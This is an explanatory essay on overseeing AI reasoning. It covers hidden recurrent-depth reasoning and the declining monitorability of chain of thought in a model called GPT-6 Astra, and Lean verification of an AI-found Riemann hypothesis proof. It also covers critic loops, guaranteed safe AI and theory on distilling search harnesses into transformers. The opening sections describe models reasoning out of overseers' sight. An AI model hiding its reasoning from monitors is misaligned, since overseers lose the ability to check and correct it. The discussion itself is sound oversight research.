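Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute and pass on. Webtekno's Turkish report *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes "recurrent depth", a technique in which the model processes a query in several rounds without writing out each one. According to *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026), an interim result loops back through the transformer several times before the model produces the next readable token.

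In the Carmen example, one round might arrive at something equivalent to 3X + 100 = 400, the next at 3X = 300, and the third at 100, though real activations don't divide up so neatly. The model then writes only "100". The harness records the question and the answer, but it can't record the equations because the model never wrote them as text.

If a harness's owner runs the model on their own computers, the harness can save the activations. These are very long lists of numbers, and Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that turning them into reliable oversight of agents would take further breakthroughs. The harness can also ask the model how it got 100, but the model writes that explanation after the answer, and it may not match how the model got there. Finally, the harness can reject any answer that arrives without written steps. This guarantees that there are steps to read, but not that the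 model used them if it can do the sum without them.

The question became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed the model partly with a technique that improves its abilities and hides its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but did not say what was wrong with it. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* adds that OpenAI denied that Astra reasons in a hidden layer. OpenAI said that the model writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintended. In October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* described an architecture change that lets OpenAI's models compute for longer before writing each token.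 Korbak and Balesni, who by then had both worked at OpenAI, were among the researchers who had raised concerns there.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how Astra works. The effect is less disputed, because OpenAI's own safety document for the model reported that its reasoning had become substantially harder to monitor. Whatever the cause, a harness has less of that reasoning to read.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how much reasoning models can do without writing out the steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, says that Astra silently solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. The argument from necessity still applies to longer tasks, but the range of tasks a model can do silently has grown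 a great deal, and a decision about a leaking kettle probably falls well inside it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's November system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, indicate that overseeing the newest models is getting harder.

The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the decline in written reasoning to the models' architecture, training methods and growing abilities, and to the wish to save computing power. Earlier OpenAI research had found that a fairly small model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to do the same work. A shop that wants to read why its refund desk paid out may have to accept the extra computing when it chooses the model, because it can't add the missing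 steps to the harness later.

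## Checking answers from outside: the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A program may be able to check a model's answer even when nobody can read how the model reached it. In mathematics, such a check can guarantee that the answer is correct, and in November 2026 one settled the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in the field.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which its value is 0. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all of them except −2, −4, −6 and so on are complex numbers with real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalized version for a family of related functions. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean,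 a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

A day later, the communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct.

### A proof of two lines

The refund desk's reasoning about the kettle makes a small example of a Lean proof:

```
theorem refund_due (leaks faulty due : Prop)
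    (a : leaks) (b : leaks → faulty) (c : faulty → due) : due := by
  have d : faulty := b a
  exact c d
```

The first two lines are the statement that a refund is due if the kettle leaks (a), a leaking kettle is faulty (b), and a faulty kettle means a refund is due (c). The last two lines are the proof. The first of these applies b to a, which gives "faulty", and names the result d. The second applies c to d, which gives "due".

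At each step the checker compares what a rule needs with what the author supplies. Rule b needs "leaks", and a supplies it, so the step passes. If the author had skipped a line and written `exact c a`, the checker would have rejected it, because c needs "faulty" and a supplies only "leaks". The checker has no information about kettles, so the proof would still pass if you replaced the three words with any others.

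Lean is a large program, but only a small part of it, the kernel, checks whether a proof is valid. The rest translates the shortcuts that people and models write into elementary steps that the kernel can check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) calls the translating part "untrusted by design". The kernel has to reject a bad proof even if somebody has tampered with everything around it. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small for a similar reason, so that people could test it completely.

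Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel lacked a necessary check. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers, led by de Moura, had a fix one hour after receiving the report. Checking with several kernels is still worthwhile if they are up to date, since the false proof needed a different bug in each kernel to pass both.

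Lean's kernel and several independent ones accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good Claude is at mathematics.

### Six weeks to find, minutes to check

According to Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began serious work on October 6 and reached the generalized result on November 16. Andrew Sutherland of MIT later ran the finished proof through the independent checkers. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

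Much of the direction came from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in an area of mathematics where it is easier. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that tool with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out the chain's length. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Some program around the model must also have divided the work and kept the finished pieces, because 17 million lines are far more than a model can take in at once.

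In principle, a checker can find proofs without any model. A simple program could generate every text, shortest first, submit each to Lean, and eventually reach any proof that exists. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10³⁴ texts of 20 characters, and even the first line of the kettle proof is longer than that. At a billion checks per second, trying them all would take about 300 quadrillion years. The model and the mathematician contributed a way to avoid nearly all of these candidates.

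The effort to shorten the proof gives more direct evidence of what a simple program can and can't do. ITHome's Chinese report *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a volunteer project that used automated tools to delete whatever the final theorems did not use. The tools could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled in Lean without errors. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave direction and suggestions. Sernau described expanding the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplifying that, and then packing it up again. Some parts needed new arguments.

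Rewriting on this scale would have been reckless without a checker, since one false step can invalidate a proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the 76,000-line version on November 26 and found no errors. Sutherland's checks also came out well.

### What people still had to confirm

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the one they care about. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

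Someone would have noticed that error, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds an assumption that can never hold, the proof compiles and appears to settle a famous problem.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was unusually small. Mathlib already contained a formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described before anybody had a proof. In ordinary notation it says:

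for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2

Anyone who knows the hypothesis can compare this line with it. The symbol ζ stands for a longer definition in Mathlib, which also has to be right. Experts had examined that definition, and Loeffler and Stoll's project had used the same body of definitions to prove known results about primes. Those proofs would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong. Sutherland added a similar test by using the new proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

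The communities checked three more things, following questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **It proves the right statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** The kernels checked an exported copy containing no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

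Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, looked for hidden assumptions in the proof. A Lean author can declare anything to be an axiom, including the result to be proved, and Lean will accept whatever follows from it. Rubinstein found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run the checks, but the compiler and the kernels determined the results, and anyone can repeat the checks with the scripts Rubinstein published.

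Other results are harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, which a reader has to read to understand the theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but with a different argument from the paper's.

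A checked proof may also leave people without an explanation. When Anthropic released the 76,000-line version, no mathematician had read all of it. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove. The theorem is certain, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere still has much work to do to understand them.

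### Proposing and criticising in a loop

A model can write Lean code, read the error message when the checker rejects it, and try again. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues described the general form of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that language models could neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. Their design works as follows:

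1. The model receives a problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of critics examines the plan. Some test whether it is correct, using a formal description of the task, and others judge matters such as style.
3. A controlling program collects the objections and adds them to the model's next input.
4. The loop repeats until the plan passes the correctness tests or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

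Any plan the loop outputs has passed the critics' checks, however poor the model is, but a poor model produces fewer such plans.

The main tests used standard planning puzzles. In Blocks World, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages. On average, about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote alone could be carried out and reached the goal. With a plan checker and up to 15 rounds of criticism, it solved 82% of the Blocks World problems and 70% of the Logistics problems.

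In a third version, called Mystery Blocks World, the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. The logic stayed the same, so the checker worked as well as before, but the success rate was only about 10%. The model evidently relied on familiar words to make good proposals, and a perfect checker couldn't make up for that.

Those percentages are now out of date, and the first half of the 2024 title has not held up. Later in 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, without a critic. It solved 97.8% of the Blocks World problems and 52.8% of the mystery version. In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program, although it did worse when they disguised the words.

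The argument for a critic has held up better. A model that solves 97.8% of 600 problems still gets 13 plans wrong, and nothing in its output reliably shows which ones. The loop's guarantee still holds as models improve, though it matters less often. Like Sterling's billing rules, the guarantee is only as good as the formal description it relies on.

### When the thing to check is the world

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much of what people want from an AI system can't be definitely tested. For example, whether an action will injure somebody depends on the world, and no library contains a one-line definition of injury.

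David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way to extend formal checking to such questions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to inspection by others, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

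Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump for a patient whose blood sugar is 180. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that, according to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 30 to 50 points. The specification requires that it never fall below 70. The system proposes two units. In the worst case they lower the level by 100, to 80, so the verifier can prove the dose is safe. It can't prove this for three units, which could bring the level down to 30.

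Suppose the patient has been running, and each unit lowers the level by 60. Two units then bring it down to 60, which is dangerous. Every step of the proof is valid, but one of its premises was false, and like the kettle proof, it shows only what follows from its premises.

Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 forum post. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Dickson thinks nobody is close to having a good enough model for the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered disease. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are rarely available in biology.

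Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They replied that a world model only has to cover whatever bears on the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. The pump's designers could widen the range to between 30 and 80 points per unit, which covers the run. The verifier would then reject two units but approve one, which would leave the level at 100 or higher. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple, safe fallback when they disagree. AI systems could do much of the work of building the models, which people would then examine.

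The drawback of the wider range is that a patient who has not been running gets half the insulin and keeps a higher blood sugar. The fallback helps only if a bad prediction is detected in time. Insulin acts over hours, so a reading that falls too fast may come after the second unit is in the body.

These look like ordinary engineering problems for an insulin pump, because it has one kind of action, its specification is a number, and doctors have measured how insulin works. The reply is much less convincing for an agent with a browser. To prove that submitting a web form is harmless, a verifier would need a world model that covers what the recipients, who were homicide detectives in the Philadelphia case, will do with the form. If the model allows for every reaction they might have, the verifier can approve almost nothing, so somebody has to decide which reactions to leave out, and why.

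Even if AI writes the world model, people must still judge whether it is right. Mathematicians could compare the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis with one they had known for their whole careers. But a formal model of how people respond to an agent's actions might run to millions of lines, and there is no agreed original to compare it with.

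## Search supplied by a program: an experiment in training a harness into a model

Lean's kernel could reject a bad step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not choose the next one. Some harnesses can do this by keeping a list of partial solutions, picking the one the model should extend, and going back when a line of work fails. Computer scientists call this search. It is a form of compositional reasoning because it combines many small steps into a solution.

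People who expect models to absorb their harnesses predict that training can move the search into the model. If so, a program might do this combining only for a while. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, an October 2026 paper by Jingchu Gai, Adam Block and Andrej Risteski, tests this prediction with small models and proves a limit on it.

### A teacher and a student of the same size

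Gai, Block and Risteski train a small transformer, the base model, on correct solutions to a task. They put it inside a search harness and call the combination the teacher. Then they train a student, a model of the same size, on records of the teacher's runs. Each record lists every step the teacher tried and every time it backtracked. At test time the student has to write out such a record without the harness. If it does as well as the teacher, its weights now supply the search that the harness did.

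The base model has two layers and about 680,000 parameters (weights), so the researchers could afford to train many variants from scratch. They used two tasks:

- **Brackets.** The model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. In training, the four kinds appear 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. A second test reverses these frequencies.
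- **Sokoban.** A player on a 5 × 5 grid pushes a box onto a target, around as many as three walls. Most training puzzles have short solutions. The second test has mostly long ones.

One of the two harnesses backtracks. The base model proposes a bracket or a move, and a verifier estimates the chance that the base model would go on to finish correctly, both before and after the proposed step. The harness then goes back with probability

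1 − (chance after the step) / (chance before it),

or with a small minimum probability if that is larger. If a move cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15%, the harness goes back 75% of the time. To estimate the chance in a test, the verifier can let the base model finish the puzzle 1,000 times and count the successes. A cheaper version uses a small classifier trained to predict the result.

The other harness runs A* search, a standard algorithm from 1968, on the Sokoban puzzles. It keeps a queue of board positions and scores each one by adding the number of moves made so far to the box's distance from the target. A position reached in four moves, with the box three squares from the target, scores 7. The program always continues from the position with the lowest score. It adds only the two next positions that the base model rates most likely, whereas ordinary A* adds every legal one.

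### What the students failed to learn

On Sokoban, the A* teacher solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of those in the second test, while the backtracking teacher solved 76.5% and 60.5%. Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the base model, which had never been trained on a search. Students that started as copies of the base model performed about the same after training on the records as before, well below the teacher. The bracket students followed the same pattern.

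A poor training recipe could have caused this, so the researchers varied the recipe:

- They mixed the records with anything from 0% to 100% ordinary solutions. The first 30% helped the backtracking students a lot, and more than that hardly mattered.
- They trained for 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 steps, which added only a few points.
- They used 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 records, which made almost no difference.
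- They took some of the records from the harder puzzles, which helped a little on those puzzles.
- They tried four formats for the backtracking records, with and without the verifier's scores, and repeated the training from scratch with four random seeds.

No same-size student reached its teacher. Too little data or training therefore seems an unlikely explanation, at least for this way of training.

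The teachers had large advantages, though. Plain A* can find a shortest solution to a 5 × 5 Sokoban puzzle without a model, using only the rules of the game and the distance measure. The model's advice saved work by making the records about 36% shorter, but the near-perfect score comes almost entirely from the program. The backtracking teacher could use 1,000 trial completions for a single estimate. Its student had to either predict the verifier's score as another word in the record or work without it.

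Seen this way, the experiment is good evidence that a program can supply the search. It is weaker evidence about why the student can't.

### Three changes that narrowed the gap

The researchers then made the student more powerful relative to the harness, in three ways.

They trained students of 12 sizes, from 100,000 to 11.5 million parameters, on the same records. Larger students did better in every setting. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest outperformed the teacher. With A*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

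A simpler harness deletes the last four brackets when a verifier flags the last bracket as a mistake, so that the model can write them again. The student learns to write a special mark when it has made a mistake. The table shows the percentage of valid strings.

| | Usual frequencies | Reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Base model with the harness and a perfect verifier | 99.6 | 87.3 |
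| Student, trained on records from a slightly mixed set | 97.0 | 67.7 |

Gai and colleagues conclude that the student recovers the teacher's accuracy at the usual frequencies. That seems generous if the teacher has a perfect verifier, and there was little room for improvement anyway. At the reversed frequencies, the student gained less than 3 of the 22 points that the harness added. The student now judged when to delete the four brackets, but a small program still deleted them whenever the student wrote its mark.

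**Longer written reasoning.** The third experiment used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. In (7 + 8) × 3, for example, 7 + 8 gives 4, because 15 leaves a remainder of 4, and 4 × 3 then gives 1, because 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Each problem took 20 steps, one per operation. The researchers trained three-layer models to write out only the first few steps and then the answer.

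Without a harness, models that wrote few steps did badly. Accuracy rose with the number of written steps and jumped between 18 and 19, where the number of steps left to do without writing them down falls from two to one. Models that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as with the harness. This result is more informative than the fact that the harness helped, which was almost certain because its verifier compared each of 16 proposed steps with the correct solution.

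### The same test on competition mathematics

The researchers then tested whether the pattern holds for a real language model, using Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a set of competition problems. The harness arranges calls to the model in a tree. At the bottom, the model solves the problem many times independently. At each higher level, it reads a few solutions from the level below and writes a new one, until a single answer remains at the top. No outside verifier checks any of the solutions.

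The largest tree has 64 attempts at the bottom, then 16 merged solutions, then 4, then 1, for a total of 85 calls. It answered 43.6% of the problems correctly, against about 31% for a single call. The student model, trained to write a whole tree's worth of attempts in one go, levelled off near 36%, which is perhaps two fifths of the gain. Students of small trees recovered most of their teachers' improvement, but students of trees three levels deep did much worse.

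Changing more of the student's weights in training hardly helped, with one such change adding 2.2 points. When a 4-billion-parameter student replaced the 1.7-billion-parameter one, it scored higher than the teacher. This doesn't show that the larger student learned the harness, because it was presumably better at mathematics even before training on any records. That may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers, since a somewhat larger model called once can replace a smaller one called 85 times.

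The paper also reports that modest harnesses gave no clear benefit to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in writing Olympiad proofs. Its developers first trained it on proofs from a 685-billion-parameter model and then rewarded it for good proofs of its own. They reported that their own harness, which repeatedly merges proofs from a pool, raised the model's score on one benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens.

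Gai and colleagues gave the same small but strong model four smaller trees, of five to seven calls each, on 300 problems of medium difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero for all four trees, but the researchers ran each problem only once, so they could have missed a small benefit. A tree of 40 calls did clearly better than a single call, but its record was about 1.4 million tokens long. That is more than five times what the model can take in at once, so nobody could have trained a student on the complete record.

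### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

The experiments suggest that a small model cannot carry out some searches in the space it has. To prove such a limit, the researchers use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates through which bits flow in one direction. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth measures how many operations must happen one after another, since gates at the same level can work at the same time.

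AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. As *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) notes, AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority, so TC0 is strictly larger. For example, an AC0 circuit can tell whether anybody in a large electorate voted yes, but not whether at least half did.

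A transformer fits this description well because it has a fixed number of layers and mostly adds up weighted numbers, which majority gates can do. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC0. These results make assumptions about how precisely the model stores its numbers.

NL is defined by memory. Imagine someone looking for a route through a city of one-way streets who can remember only the current junction and the number of streets taken so far. At each junction they guess which way to go. If a route exists, some lucky series of guesses reaches the destination, and if none exists, no series does. NL contains the problems that a computer can solve in this way, with lucky guesses and a memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The class L has the same small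 memory and no guessing. The classes are nested:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

P contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

Finding a route through one-way streets is one of the hardest problems in NL, because any other NL problem can be turned into a street map. Each possible state of the small-memory computer becomes a junction, and each legal step from one state to the next becomes a street. The computer answers yes exactly when a route leads from its starting state to an accepting one. An AC0 circuit can draw this map because whether a street exists depends on at most one bit of the original input.

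### A route through five junctions

The theorem compares two ways of finding out whether a route exists. In the first, a harness does the searching and asks the model only whether a street runs directly from one junction to another. Consider this map, on which A and B are connected in both directions and every other street is one-way:

```
B <----> A ----> C ----> D ----> E
```

The model receives the map as a table of 25 entries, one for each ordered pair of junctions, with a 1 where there is a street. To look up the street from u to v, a circuit computes

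E(u, v) = OR over all i, j of ( Aᵢⱼ AND [u = i] AND [v = j] )

Only the term for the right pair can be true. A bigger map needs more terms, but the circuit can evaluate them all in parallel, so its depth stays the same. The lookup is therefore in AC0.

The harness runs a breadth-first search from A to E. It keeps a visited set of all junctions found so far and a frontier of those found in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about streets from frontier junctions to junctions outside the visited set.

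| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Streets found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B, A→C, A→D, A→E | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B→D, B→E, C→D, C→E | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | D→E | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | E | none left | none | A, B, C, D, E |

The frontier is now empty, so the search stops. E is in the visited set, so a route exists. The visited set also keeps the harness from looping between A and B, since the harness never queries a street back to A. If the last street ran from E to D instead, round 3 would find nothing and the answer would be no.

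This works on every map. After k rounds, the visited set contains exactly the junctions that can be reached by at most k streets. Each junction enters the frontier at most once, so the harness sends at most one question about each ordered pair, or at most N² questions for N junctions. The limit here is 25, and the search used nine. The harness has to store three lists of N bits and a few counters.

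So a program that only keeps lists can turn a trivial ability, reading one entry in a table, into the ability to solve one of the hardest problems in NL. The program does all the combining outside the model, which directly answers the division view. But it must be given a complete list of junctions, a start, a destination and correct answers to its queries, and a problem such as deciding whether a shop should refund a leaking kettle doesn't come with a list like that.

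### Why a short answer is not enough

The second way is to give a model the whole map and ask whether a route exists. Gai, Block and Risteski let the model write out some reasoning, but limit it to a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They show that this much reasoning adds nothing essential.

Suppose the model writes with an alphabet of four symbols, the input has 1,023 bits, and the reasoning is 10 symbols long, which is log₂ 1,024. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible texts of this length. That is 1,024², and for longer inputs the number still grows only as the square of the input length, so there are few enough texts for a circuit to have a separate branch for each. Each branch checks, symbol by symbol, whether the model would write that text and then answer yes. The branches run in parallel, and a final OR gate outputs 1 if any of them passes. The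 whole circuit is only two gates deeper than a circuit for the model alone.

The rest of the proof is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fixed-depth model with logarithmically short reasoning could answer the route question correctly for every map.
2. Then a TC0 circuit could answer it too, by the construction with one branch per text.
3. An AC0 circuit can turn any NL problem into a street map. Connecting that circuit to the one from step 2 still gives a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size.
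4. So every NL problem would be in TC0. If NL does not lie in TC0, no such model exists.

CRANE's theorem about strict output formats dealt with the same kind of map, for a model that had to answer in one pass. Gai and colleagues extend the limit to short reasoning and add the comparison with a harness.

The limit is on getting all inputs of every length right. A model may still get most maps right, or every map below a certain size, and a large enough model can handle a map with five junctions. The theorem also doesn't cover the mistakes that build up over long tasks, because it describes what a model could compute if it made no errors.

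### What longer reasoning buys

The proof doesn't work for long reasoning. If the model can write as many symbols as the input has bits, the number of possible texts becomes 4¹⁰²³, and no circuit of reasonable size can have a branch for each. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows how a transformer's computing power grows with the length of its reasoning. They first showed that reasoning of logarithmic length keeps a transformer within L, then tightened this bound to TC0 in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), with the one-branch-per-text argument that Gai and colleagues later used.

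| Length of the written reasoning, for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | More, especially for problems that require steps in sequence |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Breadth-first search takes polynomial time, so a suitable model with enough room to write could carry it out without the harness. It would write down the frontier and the visited set after each round, and this text would replace the harness's lists. But the model could leave out a junction when updating the text, an error the program doesn't make.

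The theorem applies only when a model answers immediately or after a few tokens, as the refund desk's model would if its owner turned off reasoning to save money. Most current reasoning models write far more than that before they answer.

The theorem also fits the paper's own experiments only loosely. The students there wrote out whole searches rather than brief answers, so their output grew with the length of the search. The theorem doesn't rule out a fixed-depth model succeeding that way, so it can't by itself explain why the students failed. They may have failed because two layers were too few for the work each step required, or because they had no verifier. The success of larger students fits the first explanation, but a larger model may also be better at predicting what the verifier would report.

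Adding layers can also remove the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer can solve the route problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the map's size. Engineers can get a similar effect by running the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results showing that such looped models, given one loop for each step of written reasoning, can do everything that written reasoning can, and in some cases more. With this recurrent-depth technique, a model could search the map without writing anything down.

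A harness has to do more than call the model many times. *Let Me Think!* (2025) compares one long chain of reasoning with many short ones, combined by majority vote, on a related problem about connections in a graph. Under a standard assumption, the long chain can solve a version of the problem that the vote cannot. Voting adds only one layer of majority gates to the computation. The breadth-first search gets its power from using each round's answers to decide what to ask in the next.

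### Whether the assumption still stands

The limit on the model depends on the assumption that NL is not contained in TC0, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. The lack of a proof is more notable than it would have been a year earlier, because AI systems and mathematicians settled several old questions in the field in late 2026.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which had held that a computer can solve certain problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) notes that hundreds of studies relied on it. The refutation doesn't affect the route problem, which everybody already knew how to solve quickly, but it shows that widely believed assumptions can be wrong. Most of the field had built on the hypothesis, although one expert, Ryan Williams of MIT, had publicly doubted it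 for years.

William Hoza's proof of November 20 that NL equals UL comes closer. It is the subject of a post that appears below the later *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on Computational Complexity, a blog by Lance Fortnow and William Gasarch. UL is the version of NL in which at most one series of guesses may succeed. According to *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026), written while the question was still open, settling whether NL equals UL would be a big step towards finding out whether NL equals L, meaning whether the guessing is needed at all. Even if the guessing isn't needed, the theorem could still hold. Its assumption would then amount to L not lying in TC0, which most researchers also believe.

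A proof of the assumption doesn't seem near either. Four days after Hoza's result, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity about Anthropic's proof that VP and VNP differ. These are classes of polynomials, which circuits compute by adding and multiplying. Fortnow called the proof the field's most important result of the year so far, but judged that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, such as those in the theorem. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes another possible advance, which Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed in a long OpenAI preprint. By their analysis, the preprint shows that circuits that check a list for duplicates need slightly more gates than any fixed multiple of the list's length. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only proportional to the length. Independent specialists still have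 to verify this part of the argument. To prove the assumption, someone would have to show that fixed-depth circuits for the route problem need more gates than any power of the input's length.

Researchers still treat the matter as open. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026) places the route problem outside TC0 only by assuming that L and NL differ, and the limits on transformers in *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) are also conditional.

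If somebody proved that NL lies in TC0, there would no longer be a reason in principle why a fixed-depth model could not find the route by itself. The half of the theorem about breadth-first search would still hold, because its proof does not depend on any assumption about these classes.

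## Composition over a million steps: the Tower of Hanoi experiments

In the route search, a program combined nine small answers from a model into one large answer. People who think the model itself must be able to do the composition can draw on an older argument about what it takes to understand a sentence.

### "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John"

Every native speaker of English who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn built an argument on this observation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compared a speaker with somebody who has memorised an enormous phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because they could have learned one entry and not the other. Real speakers and thinkers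 don't have such gaps. This property is called systematicity.

The explanation seems to be that the two sentences consist of the same parts, joined by the same rule, so anyone who has the parts and the rule can form both. If thoughts are like sentences in this way, a mind must contain something like symbols that it can rearrange.

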